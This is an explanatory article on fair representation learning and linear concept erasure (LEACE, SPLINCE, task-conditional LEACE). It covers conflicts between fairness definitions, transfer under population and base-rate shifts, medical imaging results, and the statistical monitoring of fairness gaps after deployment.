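The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But the original score satisfied equalized odds exactly, while under the new score both error rates differ between groups by more than 9 percentage points.

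If unqualified people instead score the same in both groups, the equation requires d_A to be 0.6 times d_B. The whole penalty then falls on qualified people in group A, whose lead over unqualified people is smaller than in group B.

Whether this is unfair depends on how accurately the labels measure the base rates. If the labels wrongly mark many qualified people in group B as unqualified, the offset may cancel a bias in the original scores, which is the usual defence of demographic parity. If the labels are right, the offset penalises people in group A because more of the others in their group are qualified.

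### Why a better eraser can't avoid the offset

He and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers every case in which the outcome is associated with the attribute, meaning that base rates differ. If a representation linearly guards Z, no linear score based on it can meet both of these conditions:

- Among people with the same true outcome, the average score is the same in both groups.
- The average score differs between qualified and unqualified people.

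The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the first condition holds, and let g₁ and g₀ be the average scores of qualified and unqualified people. A group with base rate p then averages g₀ + p × (g₁ − g₀), so the groups' averages differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (g₁ − g₀)

Guardedness requires this to be zero. Since the base rates differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score is the same for qualified and unqualified people.

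The second part of the proposition covers representations that are fully independent of Z, and all scores, linear or not. It restates the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds for representations. A more thorough eraser therefore extends the problem to nonlinear classifiers rather than solving it.

The offset has to come from other features in the representation. When the test result was the only entry, LEACE gave everyone 0.4, which removed all the signal. A richer representation can keep some signal because it also contains features, such as hobbies or languages, that differ between equally qualified members of the two groups. A linear score can use those features to lower group A's average. An eraser meant to stop a model from using group membership can therefore leave a score that depends on group membership in a new way. Parikh and colleagues make a similar point about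 medicine, where full independence can require a model to treat similar patients from different groups differently.

### SPLINCE

One response is SPLINCE, an eraser proposed in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025). Like LEACE, it removes all covariance between the representation and the protected attribute, but it also leaves the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. It makes the smallest average change to the representation that satisfies both constraints.

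A simple example is a representation with two uncorrelated coordinates, in which the groups' averages differ only on the first. Qualified people average 1 point more than unqualified people on both coordinates. LEACE sets the first coordinate to a constant, so qualified people keep their advantage only on the second. SPLINCE replaces the first coordinate with a copy of the second, shifted to match the first coordinate's original average. The copy has the same average in both groups, and qualified people are still 1 point ahead on each coordinate.

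An employer whose fixed scoring rule adds the two coordinates would see a 2-point difference between qualified and unqualified people after SPLINCE, and a 1-point difference after LEACE. But an employer who trained a new linear classifier would gain nothing from SPLINCE, because a second copy of a number adds no information. Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that a retrained linear classifier makes identical predictions after any two erasers that delete the same directions, unless it is trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

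They therefore tested cases that the theorem doesn't cover. In one, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors in Bias in Bios and varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training data. After erasure, they retrained the last layer with regularisation and tested it on biographies in which profession and gender were unrelated. As the correlation in the training data grew stronger, SPLINCE preserved more accuracy than LEACE, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier was least accurate.

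In another test, they edited language models without retraining them and measured what made a model continue a sentence with "he" instead of "she". For Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a job's male stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. This multiplier fell to 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For factual gender information, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress", the multiplier was 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE removed the stereotype but made this model rely more on the facts than before.

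SPLINCE still equalises the groups' average scores, so it falls under demographic parity, and Proposition 1 applies to it. If d, the difference between qualified and unqualified people, is equal in both groups, the offset is proportional to d, so an eraser that preserves d also preserves the offset.

### Erasing within each outcome

He and colleagues' task-conditional LEACE instead compares the average representations of qualified people in groups A and B, and does the same for unqualified people. It then deletes the directions in which these averages differ, at most two, using the same whitening steps as LEACE. Fitting the eraser requires the outcome and attribute for every training example, but the result is a single formula that can be applied to a new applicant without either.

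Every linear score now has the same average in both groups among people with the same outcome, so the offset disappears. But guardedness no longer holds across the whole population. If qualified people score 1 higher on average than unqualified people, group A's overall average is 0.2 above group B's, which is the gap the base rates imply.

| Eraser | What it equalises | What remains in the example | Closest fairness definition |
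|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Average scores of the two groups | Group A scores 0.2 below equally qualified people in group B | Demographic parity |
| SPLINCE | The same, while preserving covariance with the task | The same offset | Demographic parity |
| Task-conditional LEACE | Average scores of the two groups within each outcome | Group A's overall average is 0.2 higher | Equalized odds |

These definitions are only the closest matches, because equal averages don't guarantee equal selection or error rates at a given threshold. None of the three erasers is designed for calibration or predictive parity. Parikh and colleagues show that even full independence within each outcome generally conflicts with calibration when the outcome is associated with the group.

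Task-conditional erasure also depends on accurate outcome labels. In the earlier example, each group had 500 qualified people, but the data marked 200 of those in group B as unqualified. Group B's "unqualified" applicants would then look better, on average, than group A's, because 200 of the 700 really are qualified. The eraser would delete that difference as information about the group, along with some of the evidence of real ability.

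Correct labels can cause trouble too if they are coarse. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. Making the sick patients in both groups look alike would hide a difference in severity that a doctor needs to know about.

### Chest tubes and faces

The most realistic test by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The outcome was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was a visible chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat it. The tube makes a good stress test because it is so strongly associated with the outcome, though it isn't a protected attribute in the legal sense. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, a difference of about 0.77. Let d be the average score gap between patients with and without a pneumothorax. If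 d is the same with and without a tube, LEACE has to place patients with a tube 0.77 × d below patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. A patient with both a pneumothorax and a tube would then score only 0.23 × d above a patient with neither.

The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5. The figures below are for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs.

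| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| With a tube, against patients with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Without a tube, against patients with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

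Before erasure, the linear classifier was better at detecting pneumothorax in patients with a tube than in untreated patients, probably because it used the tube as a clue. After LEACE, it was much worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients with a tube, as the offset predicts. Task-conditional LEACE avoided this reversal and recovered about three quarters of the lost performance. SPLINCE didn't help, and its results for retrained linear classifiers stayed within 0.01 of LEACE's.

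The neural network lost little under either eraser, because linear erasure constrains only linear classifiers. For the same reason, a neural network could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. This evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which makes the task-conditional eraser hard to fit accurately.

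He and colleagues also tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In each pair, such as smiling and high cheekbones, one attribute was the task and the other was erased. The associations between paired attributes ranged from 0 to 0.68, though most were weak. With this range, they could check whether the damage grows with the association, and in which comparisons it occurs.

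According to the theory, the harm comes from how the score ranks people from different groups. In the hiring example, the chance that a qualified person from group A outscores an unqualified person from group B falls from 92% to 87%, while the chance that a qualified person from group B outscores an unqualified person from group A rises to 96%. Among the original 2,000 applicants, pairs with a qualified person from A and an unqualified person from B are more than twice as common as the reverse, so the score gets worse overall.

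The CelebA results followed this pattern closely. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations (0.23 on average), linear classifiers lost 0.03 to 0.04 of AUROC after LEACE because of errors in comparisons between groups. Across all 85 pairs, the formula predicted this loss with an average error of less than 0.003. Task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the strongest third, made almost no difference in the middle third and was slightly worse in the weakest. After correction for multiple tests, its average improvement over all pairs was not significant on the test the researchers had chosen in advance. Task-conditional LEACE is worth using mainly when base rates differ a lot.

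### Training for one kind of independence or the other

Parikh and colleagues compared the same two targets with nonlinear methods and measured fairness directly. They trained models on five tabular datasets and two chest-radiograph tasks, aiming for independence either across the whole population or within each outcome. To make the conflict visible, they removed half of the positive cases from one group. In the tabular data, this was the group with the lower base rate. The table shows four of the seven tasks.

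| Task | Parity gap: ordinary training | Whole population | Within outcomes | Equalized-odds gap: ordinary training | Whole population | Within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Adult (US census) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Oedema on radiographs | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

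Enforcing independence across the whole population nearly eliminated the parity gap in every task. On the Dutch data, it also raised the equalized-odds gap sixfold and cut AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while enforcing independence within outcomes cut AUROC only to 0.89. Independence within outcomes reduced the equalized-odds gap in six of the seven tasks. The exception was a small dataset on crime in communities, in which one of the groups compared had fewer than 80 communities.

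Whole-population erasure increased the equalized-odds gap in four tasks but reduced it in COMPAS and both radiograph tasks. Ordinary training had probably made those models rely on group membership more than the outcomes justified, so removing some of that reliance helped. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier successes came about the same way, with erasers that removed only the excess reliance, and that complete removal would have done worse.

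Demographic parity also puts a lower limit on errors. If a classifier selects both groups at the same rate, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the error rates add up to at least 20%, and all of those errors can fall on one group.

### Why papers report true-positive gaps

Many papers erase gender across a whole dataset, which is a step towards demographic parity, but then report differences in true-positive rates, which are used to assess equalized odds. They do this partly because *Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the standard benchmark dataset, used these differences to show how a classifier can compound an existing imbalance. If a profession has 20 women and 80 men, and a recruiter's software recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men, it finds 12 women and 64 men. Women's share falls from 20% to 16%,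 and it will fall again if the next round starts from that pool. *Bias in Bios* also found that the gap correlated with each profession's gender balance even after the researchers deleted explicit indicators of gender.

Demographic parity is also an odd aim for this task. Most nurses in the data are women, so a classifier that labeled equal shares of women and men as nurses would have to mislabel many people.

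Elazar and Goldberg argued in an appendix that, in their setup, a classifier that uses a fully guarded representation satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. A useful classifier can't satisfy all three when base rates differ. Equal base rates remove this conflict, but making predictions independent of the protected attribute still doesn't guarantee equalized odds or equal opportunity. For example, if half of each group is qualified, a classifier with true- and false-positive rates of 90% and 10% in one group and 70% and 30% in the other selects half of each group.

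True-positive gaps on Bias in Bios usually shrink after erasure. *LEACE* narrowed the gap, but by much less when the classifier was retrained. Akbari and colleagues' nonlinear eraser, Obliviator, reduced the gap from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek. The demographic parity gap started at only about 0.02 and fell to 0.015 with BERT and 0.012 with DeepSeek.

These results are consistent with Proposition 1. The dataset has 28 professions, so most of them account for a small share of either gender. Base rates therefore typically differ by only a few percentage points, which keeps the forced offset small. The original classifier strongly favoured whichever gender was more common in a profession, so erasure had a large bias to remove. Bias in Bios is a good test of whether a classifier relies too heavily on gender, but we can learn little from it about what happens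 when base rates are far apart.

The usual summary, a root mean square, also ignores the direction of the gaps. If a classifier scores group A 0.5 above equally qualified people in group B before erasure and 0.2 below them afterward, the summary improves even though the penalty has moved to group A. This doesn't seem to be the main pattern with LEACE on Bias in Bios, where the gaps still tended to be in the original direction after erasure, but it did happen with the chest tubes.

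A gap can also shrink because the classifier has become less accurate. Akbari and colleagues erased dialect from representations of tweets until a classifier could identify it only 55% of the time. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, the true-positive gap fell from 0.136 to 0.091 and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When the two were strongly associated, the gap fell from 0.382 to 0.092, but accuracy dropped from 72.4% to 57.8%. The final gaps are almost identical, but only the first sentiment classifier is still useful. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) found a similar loss of accuracy with INLP on Bias in Bios, and *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) cautions against relying on the gap when the task and the attribute are correlated.

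### Fairer representations and fairer performance

Shen and colleagues compared eight training methods, including one with no debiasing, and found no correlation between hiding the attribute and narrowing the true-positive gap. The table shows five of the methods. "Recovered" is the accuracy of a neural network trained to identify the attribute from the representation, and gaps are in percentage points.

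| Method | Tweets: dialect recovered | Tweets: gap | Bias in Bios: gender recovered | Bias in Bios: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Giving the model the attribute | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Training that mixes the groups together | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

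In the last two rows, giving the model the attribute made the attribute perfectly recoverable but still produced some of the smallest gaps. Mixing the groups together hid the attribute best, but on Bias in Bios it left the gap slightly larger than no debiasing did. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which introduced RLACE, reports a similar case. Gender could still be predicted with 99% accuracy from a version of BERT trained against a linear adversary, yet the model's true-positive gap was 0.124.

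Shen and colleagues reported correlations of 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on Bias in Bios. A positive correlation would mean that fairer representations went with fairer performance. The researchers sorted the methods into five families, fitted a statistical distribution to each family's results and drew 20,000 simulated points from it. These correlations deserve less weight than the table because the simulated points add no evidence beyond the handful of methods behind them. On Bias in Bios, every method left gender at least 76% recoverable, so the study can't show what complete erasure would do.

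Other studies test whether models with more biased representations also make more biased decisions. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT, a measure of stereotyped associations between words, with gaps in true-positive rates and precision. Across several tasks and languages, positive correlations appeared only in very restricted settings, and many correlations were zero or negative.

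This is partly because the two measurements often concerned different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT applied to words from the decision task itself. This produced moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but almost none for detecting hate speech. A noticeable performance gap remained on the pronoun task even when the WEAT score was zero.

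Another measure, how easily a classifier can extract gender from a representation, is closer to what erasure changes. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) found that this measure correlated well with many measures of bias in decisions. But *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured extraction on a different dataset from the one used for the decisions and found almost no correlation (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models on Bias in Bios and found that the strength of the correlation depended on which measure of the representation the researchers chose.

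Findings on newer language models also conflict. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics before and after adapting models through prompts, and found that biases carried over. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites earlier work in which a bias score changed but behaviour didn't.

The disagreement makes more sense if bias can come from both the language model and the classifier trained on top of it. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations* proposes using the extraction measure to tell these sources apart. If a method makes decisions fairer but gender stays just as easy to extract, the language model is still biased, and the improvement may be limited to that classifier.

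## Whether a debiased representation stays fair for new tasks and populations

A firm that sells the same edited representation to hundreds of employers gains little from an improvement limited to one classifier. Those employers fill different jobs and attract different applicants, and Zemel and colleagues hoped that one clean representation would make all of their classifiers fair. Later researchers tried to guarantee this. In *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2019) derived bounds on how well demographic parity carries over to tasks not used in training. The method in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* aims to keep unfairness below a user-chosen limit, with high probability, for every downstream model and task.

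Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, called the general project "basically a futile effort". One of their two main results concerns new populations, and the other new tasks.

### A new population

Lechner and colleagues proved that if a fixed encoder gives at least two people different vectors, some classifier and some pool of applicants will produce a parity gap above 90 percentage points. The result assumes that employers may use any classifier on the vectors and that the pool may contain any mix of people from the two groups.

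The proof starts with any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others. It must accept at least one person in one group and reject at least one in the other. In a pool where everyone in the first group has the same file as the accepted person, and everyone in the second group has the same file as the rejected person, the classifier selects 100% of the first group and 0% of the second.

This doesn't contradict the data processing argument, which assumes that the representation is independent of the group. Independence depends on the population as well as the encoder, so it can fail in a new population.

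A milder change can also do serious damage. Suppose the encoder puts every applicant into one of two cells, and an employer interviews everyone in the first.

| | Group A in the first cell | Group B in the first cell | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Second population | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |

In the first population, the cell contains no information about the group, so the erasure is perfect. In the second population, which might be applicants for a similar job in another city, the ratio falls by half even though the encoder and classifier are unchanged.

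Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. This example is a little misleading because a selection rate is calculated within each group, so the expected rates would still be equal if the branch's applicants were random samples of the same two groups. Parity breaks when the mix of people within a group changes, for example because an advertisement reaches mostly the experienced members of one group.

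### A new task

The result about tasks holds even if the population never changes. Suppose that the same people apply for two jobs, and that the qualified people for one job are neither the same as those for the other nor exactly the reverse. Suppose also that base rates differ between the groups for at least one job. Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can then do both of the following:

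- allow a perfectly accurate classifier for each job
- guarantee equalized odds for each job, whatever classifier the employer uses.

To see why, let Y₁ and Y₂ record who is qualified for each job. A guarantee that covers every classifier must hold even when an employer fills the second job using the perfect classifier for the first. Equalized odds then requires Y₁ ⊥ Z | Y₂, and swapping the jobs gives Y₂ ⊥ Z | Y₁. With Y₁ as the decision and Y₂ as the outcome, these conditions are separation and sufficiency, which conflict unless base rates are equal or one variable determines the other. *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) points out this link to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

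The proof relies on an employer who uses the wrong classifier for its task. A regulator who distrusts vendors has reason to worry about such an employer. But an employer who wants accuracy would use the right classifier, and a perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. The theorem therefore rules out protection against an employer acting in bad faith, but it doesn't show that honest reuse is unfair. It also assumes perfect accuracy, and Lechner and Ben-David leave the trade-off at lower accuracy to later research.

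In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested the reuse of debiased representations for new tasks when the user isn't trying to discriminate. They trained five methods on one task per dataset, then fitted ordinary classifiers to their representations for four other tasks. One dataset came from the US census, with sex as the protected attribute. The other came from health records, and the protected attribute was whether a person was over 60.

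All five methods did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the original one, but much worse on weakly related or unrelated tasks. With the health records, some classifiers trained on the "fair" representations had larger parity gaps than classifiers trained on the raw data. Because the population was the same, representations fully independent of age would have prevented this, so these must still have contained information about age. Pouget and colleagues reported the largest gap from five training runs, which makes the results look somewhat worse than those of a typical run.

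They blame the way researchers train and test these methods. When only one task is used, keeping other information brings no benefit, and the representation can shrink to a single bit that gives the answer to that task. They rebuilt one method, FARE, with the goal of preserving the whole record. The rebuilt version did better on unrelated tasks and worse on closely related ones. It also lost FARE's main advantage, a formal limit on unfairness, because that limit generally can't be calculated for such detailed representations.

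### When base rates change

Lechner and colleagues allow any change in the population. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study one common kind, in which base rates change by different amounts in different groups. They assume that within each group, qualified and unqualified people each look the same as before, and only their proportions change. For example, a disease might become more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same.

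A fixed classifier then keeps the same true-positive and false-positive rates in each group, so equalized odds carries over exactly. Selection rates and precision depend on the base rate, so demographic parity and predictive parity can fail. In this example, group B's base rate drops from 50% to 30%:

| | Before, A and B | After, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50%, 50% | 50%, 30% |
| True-positive rate | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
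| False-positive rate | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Selection rate | 50%, 50% | 50%, 38% |
| Precision | 80%, 80% | 80%, 63% |

Asiaee and Aryan also worked out when parity can hold under both sets of base rates. If a group's base rate changes by Δp, its selection rate changes by Δp × (TPR − FPR). A system that satisfied parity before the change still satisfies it afterwards only if

Δp_A × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = Δp_B × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

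A classifier whose true-positive rate (TPR) equals its false-positive rate (FPR) meets this condition automatically, but it is useless. In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so the two base rates would have to change by the same number of percentage points, not just in the same proportion. Predictive parity instead requires the odds of being qualified to change by the same factor in both groups, if the system makes some false positives.

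The same reasoning applies to erasers. In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 30%, LEACE equalised the groups' average scores by placing group A 0.2 below equally qualified people in group B. If group B's base rate rises to 50%, the old eraser still applies that offset even though the base rates no longer differ, so group A also scores 0.2 lower on average. Task-conditional LEACE equalises averages within each outcome, and those averages would stay equal after this kind of change.

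In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 as base rates moved, while the parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also tested real datasets, but created the shifts by resampling, which made their assumption true by construction. The experiments confirm the algebra but don't show that real populations change in this way. For example, if a coaching course taught unqualified people in one group to write better applications, that group's false-positive rate would rise and equalized odds would fail too.

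Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for restoring parity. It estimates each group's new base rate from applicants whose outcomes are still unknown, corrects the scores and sets group-specific thresholds. On the Adult census data, under a moderate shift, it cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 but lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In their simulations, it also raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. The method requires knowing every applicant's group at decision time, which erasure was supposed to make unnecessary.

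### Bounds for limited shifts

If we know how far a population can move, we can limit the damage. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived such limits for a fixed classifier. One of them covers changes in who applies, assuming that people with the same features remain equally likely to be qualified:

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + √(s_A(1 − s_A)V_A) + √(s_B(1 − s_B)V_B)

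Here s is a group's old selection rate. V is the variance, over the old population, of each kind of applicant's share of the new population divided by its share of the old one.

In the two-cell example, the ratios for group A are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so V_A is 0.04 and group A contributes 0.1 to the bound. The ratios for group B are 0.6 and 1.4, so V_B is 0.16 and group B contributes 0.2. The bound is the sum, 0.3, which equals the actual gap. But the bound does not depend on the direction of each change. If group B's share of the first cell had risen to 70% instead of falling to 30%, the bound would still be 0.3, but the actual gap would be only 0.1.

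For changes in base rates, each group instead contributes the size of the change multiplied by |TPR − FPR|. In the earlier table, this gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is again the exact gap. A change in base rates can therefore widen the gap more for a classifier that separates qualified from unqualified people well than for one that separates them poorly.

Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, using classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they applied a state's 2014 classifier to its 2018 population, the bound overestimated the change in the parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. When they moved classifiers between states, the parity bound was useful only for some thresholds. Neither kind of shift matched the bounds' assumptions exactly. An employer who wants to use these bounds also has to guess how large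 a shift will be before it happens.

### When the goal is good performance in every group

In medicine, the goal is usually to diagnose each group as accurately as possible. Jones and colleagues argue that researchers often misapply fair representation learning there. They divide the features of an image into those caused by the disease and those caused by the protected attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin.

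They call a fair representation *effective* if it removes information about skin colour that ordinary training would have kept, and *harmless* if it still contains as much information about the diagnosis as the original image. Ideal training keeps skin colour only if it helps predict the diagnosis. Removal can therefore be effective only if skin colour helps in the training data, and harmless only if it doesn't help in the test data. When both sets of data come from the same distribution, removal can't be both effective and harmless.

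With ideal training and unlimited data, hiding the attribute can therefore improve diagnosis only if the training data contain a misleading pattern that won't be there when doctors use the model. The proof doesn't cover the accidental patterns that a real network can also learn from a small sample.

Jones and colleagues tested the argument in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, covering 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarially removing the attribute left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups in every combination.

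They then biased the training data against one group by corrupting its images, dropping some of its cases or changing its labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Removing the attribute helped the disadvantaged group when the bias was in the images and the attribute was easy to detect. Removal brought little benefit with the other two biases, and made both groups' results substantially worse where the attribute was hard to detect. Jones and colleagues suggest that in those cases the traces of the attribute are entangled with signs of the disease. They acknowledge that artificial biases are unlikely to capture the complexity of real ones.

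Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that corrections which closed fairness gaps on data like the training data often failed to do so in new settings. Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in those settings, which offers some support for removing protected attributes.

### The defenders' reply

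A reasonable objection to the impossibility proof for new populations is that it uses an unrealistic pool of applicants, with only one kind of person in each group. Lechner and Ben-David accept that such a worst case is unlikely in practice, but they expect any shift in the population to affect fairness to some degree.

In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) studied what a representation can guarantee when the population doesn't shift. They describe their results as complementary to those of the impossibility paper, which appeared at about the same time. They used two measures of a representation, both ranging from 0 to 1. The first, α, is how far apart the two groups' distributions are, and the second, β, is how much the distributions of people with positive and negative outcomes overlap. They proved that gaps in selection rates, error rates and their own measures of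 calibration are all at most a constant times the larger of α and β.

This gives approximate guarantees for unknown tasks if the representation predicts the outcome well. Predictions can still be unfair on tasks where it predicts poorly, but Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli argue that nobody is likely to use a classifier that can't predict its target. Their argument is less reassuring in hiring, where employers do use unvalidated scores.

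Unequal base rates also limit the guarantee. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, a representation that reveals exactly who is qualified has an α of at least 0.2, so α and β can't both be near zero. The method therefore manages the conflict between fairness definitions but doesn't remove it.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lechner and Ben-David ask anyone who claims a representation is fair to specify the tasks and populations the claim covers. Chen and colleagues say fairness guarantees need bounds on their robustness to shifts. A vendor could meet both requests by naming the population it tested and the largest shift it allows for. Someone would then have to check that each employer's applicants stay within that limit.

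### What monitoring requires

Monitoring makes erasure less appealing. According to Pouget and colleagues, a company that distributes fair representations hopes to avoid auditing every model built on them. But if fairness depends on the applicants, each employer has to collect its own evidence that its model is fair.

Checking error rates takes longer than checking selection rates, because true outcomes may not be known for months. A general monitor like the one described in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) records the group, outcome, features and decision for each person in turn. Group membership can also be reported late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines delays in reporting race, which make early estimates depend on the people whose race is already known. Once the late records arrive, an auditor can check how far off the early estimates were.

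The employer also needs enough decisions to estimate the gap in selection rates between groups. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a company that has considered three people from each group and hired one from the first and two from the second. The gap is 33 percentage points, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. When selection rates are near 50%, estimating the gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 770 people from each group. A small employer may not see that many applicants before the population changes again.

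Repeated checking is also a problem, because an employer who runs an ordinary significance test every week will eventually get a false alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update their estimate after every decision. Some have error bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which an employer needs if it may act on any week's result. *KAISEN* (2026) monitors clinical models with CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations until they cross a limit. Its designers have to balance false alarms against delay in noticing a real change. The paper presents this as a first attempt, well short of a validated clinical tool.

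Finally, the employer needs a plan for responding when monitoring detects a problem. Retraining the model doesn't reliably help. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked models that predicted complications after surgery, using more than 1.7 million cases from US veterans' hospitals over 11 years. Gaps between groups drifted both in the original models and in models that the researchers updated to maintain overall performance. When fairness was drifting, updates restored it in some cases and widened the gaps in others. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks when such a change should lead a hospital to suspend a tool. Hospitals can make that decision more easily and soundly if they have set the limit in advance.
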